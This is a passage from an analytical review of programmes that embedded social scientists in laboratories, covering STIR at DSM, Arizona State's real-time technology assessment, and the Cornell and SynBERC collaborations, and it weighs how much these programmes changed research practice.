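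In one of these sessions he met Giovanni, a postdoctoral researcher who was improving a process for making the precursor of an antibiotic. The antibiotic belongs to a class that can treat certain bacterial infections, but doctors do not use it because nobody can make it cheaply at scale. The project's justification was the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. The problem under "opportunity" was how to bring the drug to market. Under "considerations" Giovanni observed that few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics, though he expected them to start once resistance became serious.

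Stavrianakis then asked about alternatives. Giovanni suggested making enough of the drug for clinical trials, to attract a pharmaceutical partner. He also suggested approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne.

This was a good session by the protocol's standards. Giovanni talked about public health, markets and institutions, and he came up with an option beyond the obvious one. But the option led away from the project's social purpose, and he saw no conflict in that. Stavrianakis typed up the session and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping it would prompt further thought. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large pharmaceutical company in the area had recruited him.

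The example shows a gap in the method, which encourages people to consider more things and see more options but does nothing to favour options that are better for society. In a laboratory under pressure to find money, the options people think of will often be about money.

Stavrianakis's broader complaint is that the method made him an "actant", a term he borrows for something that changes what people do without taking part as a thinking person. He had hoped that he and the scientists would together identify a problem that neither could have identified alone. Instead, he reflected the scientists' reasoning back to them and left their goals unchanged. He quotes Fisher voicing a similar worry, that "we're simply doing the modern project better".

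Some of this is a disagreement about aims. STIR set out to change laboratory decisions, and an anthropologist who wanted shared understanding was likely to be disappointed whether or not those decisions changed. The antibiotic example is harder to dismiss, because it is awkward for anyone who hoped that wider reflection would serve the public.

Stavrianakis's account is also hard to reconcile with the statistics. He used the protocol more than a hundred times, which would surely count as frequent, and Fisher reports that 100 percent of frequent users recorded adjustments to research practice. Yet Stavrianakis credits no adjustment to the protocol in his article. Perhaps he thought one was too minor to mention, or perhaps he and Fisher counted differently. Either way, a study's inclusion in the 100 percent did not mean that the person who did it thought it had achieved much.

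### A company as host

Most of the hosts in the published accounts were universities, where a student can change an experiment without asking a business department. But Phelps and Fisher studied the research laboratory of a nanomaterials company, and Steven Flipse, an associate of the STIR project, went to DSM, a Dutch multinational with more than 22,000 employees. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) reports on the DSM study, which, of those described in detail, most closely resembles the situation of someone embedded in a commercial laboratory today.

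DSM assigned five researchers from one project to the study. They could opt out, but none did. They were developing a way to make a chemical component with microorganisms and renewable raw materials, to replace a version made from petrochemicals. A confidentiality agreement protected the technical details and the researchers' identities, so the paper does not name the product. Flipse interviewed each researcher at the start and the end, and held ten weekly protocol sessions in between. He added an economic perspective to the protocol's social and technical ones, because he and his colleagues thought a company's decisions would make little sense without it.

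In their main example, the project's lead geneticist had wanted to present a poster of results at a conference, but the business department had stopped him. He thought sharing the work would be good for science and for the company. During the sessions he began to consider the business side, and he resolved to lobby for permission the following year. This time he argued from sustainability and business strategy, and by the last interview he had permission to speak.

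Flipse and colleagues class this as deliberate modulation, the last of Fisher's three stages. However, Flipse had also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader. When he asked why the company had relented, the geneticist said it needed to convince the market that its process was unique. The geneticist's new argument, Flipse's conversations and the company's commercial interest all favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered.

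The other four changes were smaller:

- The fermentation researcher organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating results, including results about sustainability.
- The computer modeller looked for better arguments to persuade the team to use a particular research method.
- The researcher in charge of purification decided to collect information, some of it about sustainability, that would help him persuade management to use a certain machine.
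- The quality controller concluded that an independent organisation should check the project's sustainability calculations. DSM already did this.

None of these altered the microorganism, the process or the product. On the scale of change, they are mostly deliberation, with the symposium as a modest step towards procedure. Several involve learning to make a case that the company will accept, a skill as useful to a researcher who wants a machine as to one who has a social concern.

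The paper also finds that all five became more aware of the social and ethical aspects of their work. This is convincing for the geneticist, who could name no such aspects at first but brought up objections to genetic modification three months later. For others the difference is slight. The purification researcher described the goal as a "green" product both before and after. When asked at the end about ethical, legal and social aspects, the quality controller said he "didn't really encounter many ethical things", though he did mention ecological ones. Sustainability, which was also the product's selling point, was the social topic that came up most.

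One result does bear on whether a company could keep such a practice going. Before the study, four of the five participants regarded the sessions as an addition to their job. Afterwards all five regarded them as part of it, and one thought he had won back some of the time by working with more focus. The managers saw the value for the individuals but had hoped for a more prominent benefit to the whole company. Flipse and colleagues therefore proposed connecting social and ethical aspects to the company's key performance indicators, the measures by which it judges its projects. This would give managers a reason to care, but it would also let the company decide which social aspects count. Flipse and colleagues warn that the method must leave room for criticism if it is to be more than "a public relations tool".

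Schuurbiers described himself as a guest who could not let critical views spoil good relations, and who had no "jurisdiction" if a serious disagreement arose. Flipse and colleagues add that in a company the guest needs the approval of management as well as of the researchers. In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, a commentary on Schuurbiers's study, the sociologist Brian Wynne (2011) suggested trying the method higher up in institutions. Flipse and colleagues cite this suggestion and consider their own study a step in that direction, because DSM's researchers design experiments and mostly leave the bench work to others. The poster case suggests that the step was too small, because the geneticist was free to reflect on what the company owed to science but other people decided whether he could speak.

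### What lasted

The embedded researchers usually left after twelve weeks, so they rarely saw what happened afterwards. Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that the DSM researchers might have returned to their old habits, and that some may only have learned which answers the embedded researcher liked to hear.

The most useful follow-up comes from the director of Schuurbiers's host laboratory in Tempe. Fisher and Guston report that, a year and a half after the study, he thought some changes in practice had "stuck" and others had not. This is one director's recollection of a study he had agreed to host, but he had no obvious reason to admit that some changes had faded.

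Three of the four Tempe participants also contacted Schuurbiers several times after he left, with observations and requests about the broader side of their research. Fisher and Guston count this among the lasting effects. But only two of the four had gone through the twelve weeks of sessions. The other two were controls, who had done no more than two interviews, so at least one of the three who contacted him was a control. This makes it harder to credit the protocol with their continued interest.

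The director also thought that changes lasted only if they were related to what the graduate student wanted from the research. If he was right, a faster procedure would probably last after the visitor left, while a new habit for handling nanomaterial waste, which takes effort and doesn't help with a dissertation, would be among the first changes to be dropped.

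## Real-time technology assessment at Arizona State University

The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University (CNS-ASU) housed STIR and lasted eleven years. Its director, David Guston, hoped to help steer nanotechnology as a field, not just change decisions in single laboratories. His method was real-time technology assessment, which he and Daniel Sarewitz had proposed three years before the centre opened. It means studying a technology's likely social effects alongside the research and telling researchers about them while they can still change course.

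### The 2002 proposal

In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) presented their method as an alternative to the assessment that governments already had. The Office of Technology Assessment advised US legislators from 1974 until Congress abolished it in 1995. Its charter called for "early indications" of a technology's good and bad effects. But Guston and Sarewitz argue that offices of this kind usually needed a political request before they could start, had little contact with laboratories, and could only advise society on how to respond to what the laboratories produced.

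Moving assessors closer to the laboratory improves the timing but reduces their authority. A legislator can still pass a law or cut a budget after reading a late report, while a chemist who hears about a social concern early enough to change her experiment has no obligation to do so.

Guston and Sarewitz borrowed from constructive technology assessment, a Dutch approach of the 1980s and 1990s that fed findings back to designers so that social aspects became design criteria. They kept its dialogue between innovators and the public, left out its trials of the technology itself, and added historical comparisons and repeated surveys of opinion. They did not expect anyone to predict nanotechnology's future, and pointed out that building codes and emergency plans reduce hurricane damage even though nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far in advance.

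Their method has four components, which they wanted to run at the same time:

| Component | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical case studies | Histories of earlier technologies and of how people responded to them | Hypotheses about who may respond to the new technology, and how |
| Research programme mapping | Publications, patents and interviews with researchers | A picture of who is working on what, with gaps and trends |
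| Communication and early warning | Media coverage, opinion surveys and studies of public concerns | Signs of how attitudes are changing and which issues could stop a technology |
| Technology assessment and choice | Results from the other components, laboratory visits and public deliberation | Scenarios, possible changes to the research, and a record of any effect on it |

One of their examples is a proposal to clean polluted air by releasing artificial zeolites, crystals with pores that trap particular pollutants. People who want cleaner air may still object to inhaling the crystals. Early-warning research could reveal this concern while chemists were still designing the crystals, and mapping would identify which chemists needed to hear about it.

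Guston and Sarewitz also describe how the findings should reach a laboratory. The assessors and laboratory researchers first write a scenario, S, for the effects of the research. The researchers then meet members of the public, and together they develop alternative scenarios, S′ and S″. The researchers discuss these with colleagues and may choose different questions or applications. Everyone records the process through interviews, diaries or online surveys, and the assessors document whether S′ or S″ has emerged instead of S.

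They say the hypothesis that researchers will change their priorities in this way is testable, but these steps would not test it well. They also argue that nobody can predict how a technology will develop. If so, a laboratory could easily depart from S without having listened to anyone. The design also lacks a comparison group, as did the Boulder trial.

They acknowledged that nanotechnology was already too big for a single assessment and that people might not turn up to discuss products that did not exist. They recommended pilot projects, paid for with a small percentage of the research budget, and thought broad acceptance could take decades.

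### What the centre did

The NSF began funding the centre in 2005. According to the award abstract on Grantome, nanotechnology could be "steered toward socially desirable goals, and away from undesirable ones" if research institutions became more reflexive, meaning that they engaged in social learning that gives people a wider range of conscious choices. The university's Biodesign Institute, where many of the partner scientists worked, was to be the test bed.

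The centre's four main programmes differed slightly from the 2002 components. Historical case studies were no longer a separate component, although some historical work continued, for example on cochlear implants. Checking for effects on researchers, previously part of the assessment component, became its own programme.

The centre called its larger goal anticipatory governance. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2009 to September 30, 2010* defines this as a capacity, spread throughout society, to gather and interpret information in order to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines foresight, public engagement, and the integration of social research with laboratory work. In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz had written that technological change was largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". The later definition avoids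 this problem because its goal is preparedness, not prediction. This makes success harder to observe, because a society can become better prepared without any laboratory changing its work.

The mapping team searched publication and patent databases and found that research on nanotechnology's environmental, health and safety effects was growing fast but still orders of magnitude smaller than the field as a whole. The opinion team surveyed 1,015 members of the public in 2007, as well as the 363 nanoscientists whose views on health risks Mody cites. The scientists saw the greatest need for new regulation in surveillance and privacy, human enhancement, medicine and the environment. Among the public, the knowledge gap between the most and least educated was widening despite years of outreach.

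The centre had more trouble measuring whether researchers had become more reflective. From 2006 it interviewed its scientific partners every year about their knowledge, professional identity and practices. The 2009 round covered 18 people, not all of them scientists. The reported findings are mostly advice on how to run public engagement, along with one objection to stereotypes of scientists and one concern that integration might detract from pure research. They do not show how anyone's thinking had changed since 2006. Another project, to chart scientists' involvement over time, stalled because of faulty software. When the centre reported that its work with laboratories "tends to increase reflexive awareness", it cited STIR studies, which had their own funding.

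### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

In March 2008 the centre held its largest public exercise, in which 74 people at six sites, from New Hampshire to California, spent a month discussing the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008). The organisers advertised for volunteers and chose panels that roughly matched the population, though they were more liberal and better educated. Each participant received $500.

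Before the first meeting, the participants answered a questionnaire and received 61 pages of background reading. The reading included fictional scenes that nanoscale researchers had checked for technical plausibility. In one scene, a brain chip loads information into its owner's head overnight. In another, the authorities track people by sequencing the DNA in sewage.

Each group met in person for a weekend. All six groups then joined nine two-hour online sessions and used some of them to question five experts, including a philosopher, a specialist in medical regulation, and Stephen Helms Tillery, who worked on brain implants at Arizona State. After a second weekend in person, each group wrote its own report.

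All six groups doubted that existing regulation was adequate. Five wanted funders to put treating disease ahead of enhancement. Four thought ethicists should have a formal part in decisions about the technologies, which is a stronger role than any STIR visitor had.

The participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, and the share who were worried rose from 65 to 80 percent. But 98 percent described themselves as hopeful both before and after.

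The participants also became more confident that they could discuss such issues, but less confident that their opinions or actions could affect political outcomes. The report's summary mentions only "increased feelings of efficacy and trust". The participants may have been right to doubt their influence. The US forum was a university research project, and no public body had undertaken to respond to it. In Denmark, where this kind of forum originated, the parliament's technology board runs the forums and helps pass their recommendations to the parliament.

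Scientists helped prepare the forum and answered questions during it, but the centre does not report any laboratory using the results. Its 2009–10 account of the follow-up describes journal articles, book chapters and further surveys. In one article, two Berkeley graduate students compared the groups' reports with a Senate bill to renew the national nanotechnology programme, and argued that ordinary citizens can make recommendations relevant to policy.

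The forum also left out the step on which the 2002 proposal depended, which was to work with a particular laboratory on the future of its research. Participants instead questioned experts about technologies in general and addressed their advice mainly to government, so no laboratory had an alternative scenario to take back and discuss.

Helms Tillery's laboratory later held five discussions of ethics with two of the centre's scholars. The centre presents these discussions as a separate project and does not attribute them to the forum.

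### What changed in laboratories

By 2010, after five years, the centre counted 79 journal articles published, forthcoming or under review, and more than 380 talks. Fourteen of the articles were in journals aimed mainly at scientists and engineers, the people whose choices the centre hoped to influence. About 60 percent of the talks were to other social scientists, and roughly 13 percent were to scientists and engineers.

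The documented effects on laboratories are much fewer:

| Level of change | What changed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Science and engineering students became more aware of ethical issues after courses and laboratory discussions | The centre's summary of an evaluation |
| Deliberation | Helms Tillery's group discussed the ethics of its animal research | The discussions took place, but in 2010 the evaluation of their effect was unfinished |
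| Deliberation | Faculty in Stuart Lindsay's biophysics group reported "breakthrough" and "useful" research ideas after a 2008 workshop on public values | The scientists' own reports, with no account of what they did with the ideas |
| Procedure | Researchers went back to wearing lab coats | Strong, but the change came from Schuurbiers's STIR study |
| Research direction | A graduate student's research changed after a 2007 workshop on medical diagnostics | One line in an annual report, with no details |
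| Stopping, delaying or declining | No example | None |

Of the centre's activities, the diagnostics workshop is the best candidate for one that changed the direction of research. Cynthia Selin's *The Future of Medical Diagnostics* (2008) is the official report on it. She ran the workshop with Stephen Johnston's laboratory at the Biodesign Institute, and the participants included health policy experts and practitioners. The workshop was much closer to the 2002 design than the citizens' forum was, because a working laboratory helped imagine the future of its own research. Johnston evidently found it worthwhile, since he later invited a STIR researcher into his laboratory.

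The two accounts differ on how large the effect was. In 2010, Guston wrote that a team working on early diagnosis had changed its research focus after what appears to have been this workshop. According to the annual report, the workshop led to a change in one graduate student's research. The smaller claim is safer, though it is unclear whether the student changed topic or added a chapter.

In a later scenario exercise, scientists influenced the social scientists' work more than the reverse. In 2009–10 the centre drafted scenes about energy in 2025, such as microbes that make petrol from sunlight and carbon dioxide, and invited several hundred scientists to comment on them. Each scene drew between one and 26 responses. The staff revised the scenes to match the direction of current research more closely, which made them more plausible but did not change the scientists' own work. After a half-day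 workshop on solar fuels, the centre was able to attach a policy and society programme to a proposal for federal energy funding.

Funders, not social researchers, caused the most dramatic change of direction described in the 2009–10 report. A university project called Tubes in the Desert was developing equipment to produce biodiesel from photosynthetic microbes on an industrial scale. British Petroleum unexpectedly declined to fund the next phase. The project then found federal money and a new leader, and its goal became to get one genetically modified strain to produce and secrete as much oil as possible. David Conz, a researcher from the centre who was attached to the project, was well placed to study how the participants explained the change.

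### Capacity without control

The centre could reasonably answer the charge that it changed few research decisions by saying that it was trying to build a capacity. In its strategic plan, it aimed to show that real-time technology assessment could be done and to train people to do it. It had also promised to build capacity in the 2005 abstract, so this answer was not a late excuse. By 2010 the centre had connected its mapping, surveys and deliberations in a joint study of nanotechnology and the brain, so it could fairly say that the method worked as a way of organising research.

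But the abstract also included a plan to investigate whether nanotechnology could be steered, and the centre's evidence does not settle that. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* lists "validating anticipatory governance as a richly generative strategic vision" as its main conceptual achievement, but a vision can lead to many papers without changing how any laboratory works.

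The main objection is that the centre had no power over the decisions it wanted to influence. It could not award or refuse nanotechnology grants, or delay an experiment. In 2011–12 it found that nanotechnology's promised benefits for poor people were "not playing out well" in actual research agendas, and that the innovations on offer did not match Phoenix's sustainability problems. The centre could report these mismatches, but other people decided what to fund.

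The centre had more effect when someone with authority asked for its help. The Phoenix planning department approached it about anticipatory governance, and a graduate course that two of the centre's researchers taught with the department in 2010 shaped a draft of the city's general plan, although it did not influence a laboratory.

In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act*, written with Daemmrich to answer a request published in August 2024, Guston says that the centre designed and piloted ways to identify social concerns about new technologies and start addressing them. He also says that many, perhaps most, of the risks specific to a project come to light only through close interdisciplinary study, which is an argument for having social scientists nearby.

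He has seen social researchers who collaborate with scientists become frustrated because they could not change the overall direction of the research. He attributes this to the fact that "their numbers are too few" and that they depend too heavily on the technical project. His criticism comes close to the general objection to embedding, though he is not judging his own centre, which had independent funding.

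The centre did have a little financial leverage over some doctoral students in science and engineering, because it paid a third of their tuition and stipends in exchange for time spent at the centre. According to Guston, these students brought social questions into their dissertations and opened new areas of research, such as estimating a technology's environmental impact before anyone manufactures it. If his recollection is right, this is better evidence of a change in research direction than the diagnostics workshop is. It also suggests that the money helped, though the students who applied were probably already interested in social questions.

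Guston advised the NSF to consider social questions when deciding what to fund. He would prefer reviewers to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues as part of a proposal's intellectual merit. He expects scientists to resist this, so he thinks a separate addendum would be more practical, though he worries universities would fill it with standard text.

### What remained

The centre's funding ended in 2016. According to Guston, its ideas have since spread widely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, endorsed the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies in 2024, and a British research funder's framework for responsible innovation is "largely derived" from that approach. These changes in what institutions recommend could eventually affect laboratories, but they aren't evidence that any laboratory has been affected.

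Other writers are less impressed with the results so far. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, find that work on self-driving cars, solar geoengineering and carbon sequestration produced one-off public engagement exercises rather than whole systems of governance. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, finds anticipatory principles in the EU's AI Act but describes the use of foresight in technology policy as still piecemeal.

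The longest-lasting results were at the university. In 2015 it launched the School for the Future of Innovation in Society (pictured in the school's *SFIS Annual Report 2015-2016*, 2021), with Guston as founding director. The centre's winter school also outlasted the centre, and Guston expected the winter school to have trained more than 170 early-career researchers by January 2025.

Guston also returned to the Biodesign Institute. ASU News' *Political developments complicate efforts in responsible innovation* (2019) describes a three-year project in which he and the graduate researcher Tess Doezema studied how US scientists and government agencies understand responsibility, partly through interviews at the institute. The centre had interviewed scientists there in 2006, before most of its work with them began. Comparing the two sets of answers, ideally with those of scientists who had never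 worked with the centre, could have helped show what a decade of contact had changed.

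## Social scientists paid by the centres they studied: Cornell and SynBERC

The Arizona State centre had its own grant, so laboratories could ignore its findings but could not cut its budget. Other embedded scholars lacked this protection because they were paid by the centres they studied. The Cornell NanoScale Facility employed Ana Viseu from 2004 to 2007. SynBERC, a synthetic biology centre headquartered at the University of California, Berkeley, began paying the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleagues in 2006. Viseu and Rabinow both came to think that the arrangement could not succeed in that form.

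### A job title and a budget

According to Viseu, about 30 full-time staff run the Cornell facility's cleanroom for visiting researchers. The cleanroom holds more than $100 million of equipment, and the facility's operating budget is more than $5 million. In 2003 the facility led a bid to the NSF for a national network of 12 such sites. The NSF had asked applicants to "list the issues that will be core concerns" in the social and ethical part of their plans, and the winning bid promised to embed social scientists in the network.

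Viseu was finishing her doctorate when she interviewed for the Cornell post. The director asked whether it was too early to study nanotechnology's social implications, then asked her to name them. She replied that nobody could without further research. She left sure that she had not got the job, and she suspected that hiring someone like her had not been the director's idea. They disagreed for the next three years about whether the implications could be named in advance, though the director had some reason to want a list, since the NSF had asked for one.

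Viseu's formal title was research associate on social and ethical issues, but at her first staff meeting her colleagues introduced her as the "ethics coordinator". She explained that she was not an ethicist, that she wanted to study how the facility worked, and that she did not intend to judge nanotechnology or anyone's performance. Nobody asked a question. The label caused some trouble, because people expect an ethics coordinator to discuss the moral consequences of research. When Viseu talked about how the facility was run, she seemed to be straying from her job.

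The budget left her without allies. The director told her that 95 percent of it went on infrastructure and a small fraction on ethics: "That's why there's only one of you and not 5 of you." Viseu adds that being a young woman without a permanent post weakened her position. Six of the 25 people at that first meeting were women, and four of them left halfway through, when the manager excused the administrative staff.

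To get to know her colleagues, the social scientist learned to make nanoscale devices. She spent three nights in the cleanroom with one of the engineers and gave him a reading list on the social study of science. People who had only nodded at her before began to compliment her on how well she had done. Then the engineer told her that the director was excited too, and would include her training in the facility's annual review as outreach, the usual term for explaining science to the public. The director planned to report what the engineer had taught her, but not what she had shared with him.

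He was less pleased when she did some teaching herself. Viseu and her supervisor, Bruce Lewenstein of Cornell's science studies department, were preparing a video on social and ethical issues for 81 undergraduates across the network. Viseu overheard one of the students ask whether she was "a real scientist" and worried that they knew little about social science, so she and Lewenstein emailed all 81 two readings. In one, Lewenstein argued that social issues should emerge from research instead of from a list drawn up in advance. The other followed a fictional intern who finds that laboratory work involves politics and diplomacy.

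The next day the director came to her cubicle for the first time. He did not like the texts and said the students would not like them either. He compared them to mathematics lessons that teach the language of mathematics instead of that 2 plus 2 equals 4. He also hoped for "good survey results", although nobody had planned a survey.

Viseu acknowledges that he may just have preferred examples to theory, as many teachers would. But he ran the facility that paid her, so she could not debate his objection with him as a colleague. She said she was sorry he felt that way and telephoned Lewenstein. She did get her view across in one place, an introduction to the programme's website, which explained that nobody could list the issues in advance. It stayed online for years after she left.

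### The training videos

Viseu's most practical proposal was about safety. New users of the cleanroom had to take a day-and-a-half course and a test, but some still broke the rules. The staff discussed these violations at their weekly meetings and decided to make training videos for some of the tools. When they met to discuss which procedures to highlight and which difficulties users commonly had, Viseu suggested asking the users.

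The room went silent. Eventually someone said there were "so many problems with that", and the others agreed. The manager offered to talk to users who were "accommodating". Viseu points out that this missed the purpose of her suggestion, which was to hear from people who were having trouble with the equipment and might cause an accident.

This is the most persuasive episode in her account because readers can see the sense of the proposal without sharing her theories. It would have been a modest change in procedure, requiring a few conversations from the staff. They may have had good reasons to refuse, since some users had broken rules and might have wanted to argue about them. If so, nobody explained those reasons to her, and she had no ally in the room to press for an explanation.

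She writes that asserting her expertise distanced her from the people who paid her salary, until silence became her "most attractive option". She also cites Hackett and Rhoten, who concluded that researchers who spend years inside an organisation will try to avoid "any possibility" of harming it. They attribute this to the strain of being both insider and outsider, rather than to adopting the host's views. To someone outside the organisation, this could look much like the capture researchers have studied among bank examiners, even if the embedded person privately disagrees with her host.

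### Notes, documents and a database

In the summer of 2005, Viseu gave a talk to staff and users based on what she had observed at the facility. She chose general topics, such as disputes over what counts as contamination and who owns a tool, and named nobody. The talk seemed to go well. But at the next staff meeting, the director pointed out that she was writing things down and said everyone had to be careful about what they said in front of her.

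Viseu rightly took this as a sign of mistrust, but the director had grounds for concern. Staff talked about individual users at these meetings, and Viseu had announced when she arrived that she meant to study the facility. Ten years later she published an unflattering account that quotes him. She mentions no agreement with the facility about what she could record or publish, so each side had to guess what the other would accept.

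The month before she left, she asked for the facility's original proposal to the NSF. The facility and the NSF official who oversaw the grant both refused. The proposal set out what the facility had promised to do about social and ethical issues, so without it she could not check whether the facility was keeping those promises while she worked there. She evidently saw at least part of it eventually, because her article quotes page 31.

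At about the same time, the facility's managers asked Viseu to stay for another six months. She wonders whether they feared what a departing insider might say, though she admits she can't know. They may also have found her useful, since she had helped to organise the facility's anniversary symposium and ran a database it valued.

The database, part of the programme's website, collected references on nanotechnology's social and ethical issues. Viseu had argued against building it because other groups already did this work better, but she found that it was not negotiable. The website was always the main item in the reports for the NSF's yearly evaluation, and a larger database looked like a larger commitment to responsible research. Viseu wanted to do ethnography, the slow observation of how a group works, which may have nothing to show a reviewer after twelve months. It earned the facility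 no credit, which was enough to discourage it without a ban.

Viseu's account describes no change in how the facility operated, but she had not set out to change particular decisions. She hoped that she and the engineers would develop a new way of doing science together. A STIR visitor could count much less than that as a success, which partly explains why the STIR results look more favourable.

### Equal partners at SynBERC

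SynBERC aimed to turn biology into an engineering discipline in which people build living systems from standard genetic parts. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a repost of an article by Jennifer Gollan in the *New York Times*, puts the centre's NSF funding at about $23.3 million. The NSF required the centre to include research on the ethical, security and social aspects of its work.

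By Gollan's account, the centre hired Rabinow to evaluate the security and ethical implications of its research and report to its top administrators. Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett (not the Bennett who wrote with Sarewitz) wanted a different role. OpenWetWare's *Rabinow lab*, their group's page on a wiki for biologists, lists inventing and sustaining a new form of collaboration as a principal goal. Their programme, Human Practices, formally became one of the centre's four main research areas, alongside three biological ones.

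They wanted to avoid the genome programme's separation of ethicists from scientists. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, an early paper about the centre, Rabinow and Bennett wrote that collaboration required "more than observation and advice". Ethicists, anthropologists and biologists would work on shared problems from the beginning, and the ethicists would help shape the research as it developed.

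In his doctoral thesis, *Bio-fabrication*, Bennett (2011) says that the group wanted to design ethical "equipment", meaning aids that help people respond to new problems. He gives concrete examples from earlier bioethics, such as the protection of human research subjects after the Tuskegee affair. If Human Practices had produced something comparable, the biologists would have had something to use, but Bennett writes that how to make such equipment for synthetic biology was still an open question.

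The programme's standard of success was just as open-ended. In his slides *Human Practices*, Rabinow gives its metric as "flourishing", an ancient Greek idea of the good life. On its wiki page, the group asks what it means to be a scientist today, in terms of more than "careerism and stock options". That is a fair question for a field with close ties to industry, but a reviewer would struggle to tell whether a laboratory was flourishing more this year than last. SynBERC's ethicists had chosen an ambitious measure that was almost impossible to apply, unlike Cornell's, which was easy to count but captured little about ethics.

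According to Bennett, the biologists expected ethics to provide reassurance through communication, community building and public education. In a German review of Rabinow and Bennett's 2012 book, *Designing Human Practices*, Bundschuh notes that the social scientists had to understand the biology, while nobody expected the biologists to understand the social science.

### The dispute over security

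The relationship broke down over how to prevent and prepare for a biological disaster. DNA sequences are stored in public databases, and companies will make DNA to order. Rabinow feared that a hacker or rogue scientist could buy harmless-looking sequences and assemble a deadly virus, and he said the companies could not tell what a customer would build. He told Gollan that he had used memos, published papers and conversations with SynBERC's director, Jay Keasling, to outline practical methods to improve security, and that the centre had largely ignored these methods.

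Keasling thought it "kind of far-fetched" that a terrorist would use a company in this way, and said that synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently. The centre maintained that its DNA and proteins were the same as those biologists had used since the 1970s and posed no new threat. But Richard Ebright, a chemist at Rutgers University, took seriously the possibility that someone might create and release a deadly virus. So Rabinow was not alone in worrying, although this doesn't show his proposals would have helped.

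SynBERC's leaders also said that Rabinow had not done his job. Keasling accused him of failing to explain what he wanted to do and failing to do it. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, said that Rabinow never produced a practical handbook that the scientists or the centre's industry partners could understand. The companies had also asked for advice on how to communicate with the public in a disaster, but Costa said they never received it. Rabinow answered that his work was not difficult to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

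Costa gave the most useful explanation of what went wrong. He said the centre had wanted to carry out security proposals, but nobody would lead. The biologists were looking to Rabinow, and "he was waiting for the bioscientists to show more enthusiasm". Costa was an administrator defending his centre, but his account fits what Rabinow's group had written about its aims. Ethicists who produced a handbook alone would have accepted the division of labour they had come to replace. Still, administrators who had paid for a security programme for four years could reasonably expect a document.

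Gollan does not quote Rabinow's memos, which would be the best evidence on this point. If they contained specific steps a laboratory could have taken, Costa's complaint would look much weaker.

In March 2010 the NSF reported that parts of the security research "appear to be primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental" and that "a change in leadership will be necessary". The researchers had begun by insisting on doing more than observing. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of the programme. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until July 2011 and then resigned, telling Gollan that it worried him "how profoundly irresponsible these guys are".

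Viseu calls Rabinow's departure a dismissal, while Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, a sympathetic review of the book, calls his removal "largely unexplained". Gollan gives the most detailed account, in which Rabinow lost the leadership first and resigned later. An NSF spokeswoman declined to discuss the reasons with her. Whatever Rabinow's failings, the change put one of the centre's own leaders in charge of examining it.

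A shortage of money does not seem to explain the failure. SynBERC paid Rabinow about $723,000 over five years, roughly 3 percent of the NSF funding that Gollan reports. Gollan does not say whether this was Rabinow's salary or covered his group's work, but the share is larger than Guston estimated for research on the societal dimensions of nanotechnology. The source of the money may have mattered more. According to Viseu's summary of the 2012 book, Rabinow and Bennett were the only participants who depended entirely on SynBERC's money. The biologists therefore had less to lose if the collaboration failed.

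Bennett had meanwhile tried again at the BIOFAB, a new facility for producing standard genetic parts, where he was director of Human Practices from January 2010 to March 2011. His title was much more senior than Viseu's, but his job was no clearer. One of the BIOFAB's two directors said publicly that Bennett was there to keep the bioengineers from "slipping into nerd rapture". The other told Bennett privately that he wanted him there only because "it was useful". Bennett concluded that he had to leave.

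The term "Human Practices" outlived the collaboration at SynBERC. iGEM's *Human Practices History* (2017) traces how iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, adopted it from SynBERC. In 2008 the organisers made Human Practices a criterion for a gold medal and created a special prize for it. In 2015 they split the prize in two, one for teams that let social considerations shape their projects and the other for education and public engagement. The students do this work themselves, so it is not the partnership that Rabinow and Bennett wanted. But iGEM's judges can withhold a medal, which gives teams a reason to take Human Practices seriously that SynBERC's biologists did not have.

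### How far to trust these accounts

Most of the evidence from Cornell and SynBERC comes from people whose hopes were disappointed. The Cornell director has no chance to reply in Viseu's article. Viseu wrote it from notes and documents years after the events, and at least one date seems to be wrong. She places the episode with the student readings in the summer of 2004, although she did not move to Cornell until that December. The mistake does not affect her argument, but the conversations she reports are also reconstructions and may be inexact.

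Bennett's thesis has a closer connection to its subject, because Rabinow chaired the committee that examined it. Bennett concedes that the first phase of Human Practices met neither his group's expectations nor those of SynBERC and the NSF. But when SynBERC's research director expressed regret that it had not succeeded, Bennett "vehemently disagreed". He considered it a success because the group had diagnosed why collaboration broke down and could use the diagnosis to design the next attempt. A failed experiment can be informative, but by this standard almost any honest failure would count as a success, and the NSF had funded the work for a different purpose.

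The SynBERC critics were also a small group. Anthony Stavrianakis, who found the STIR protocol unsatisfying in Basel, was one of the graduate students who resigned with Rabinow. The two had a similar idea of what collaboration should be, so Stavrianakis's criticism of STIR and Rabinow's criticism of SynBERC are not fully independent results.

Even so, the published record may be too favourable to embedding. Viseu argues that researchers mostly don't publish their failures but describe them at conferences, "with some shame", where colleagues receive these accounts with enthusiasm. After her own talks, many others, mainly women, told her similar stories. The anthropologist Christopher Kelty told her that he had received so many emails from worried embedded social scientists that he had started a database of their names. These reports suggest that Viseu's experience was not unusual, although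 they are not a survey, and people with a grievance are more likely to write to Kelty than people who are content.

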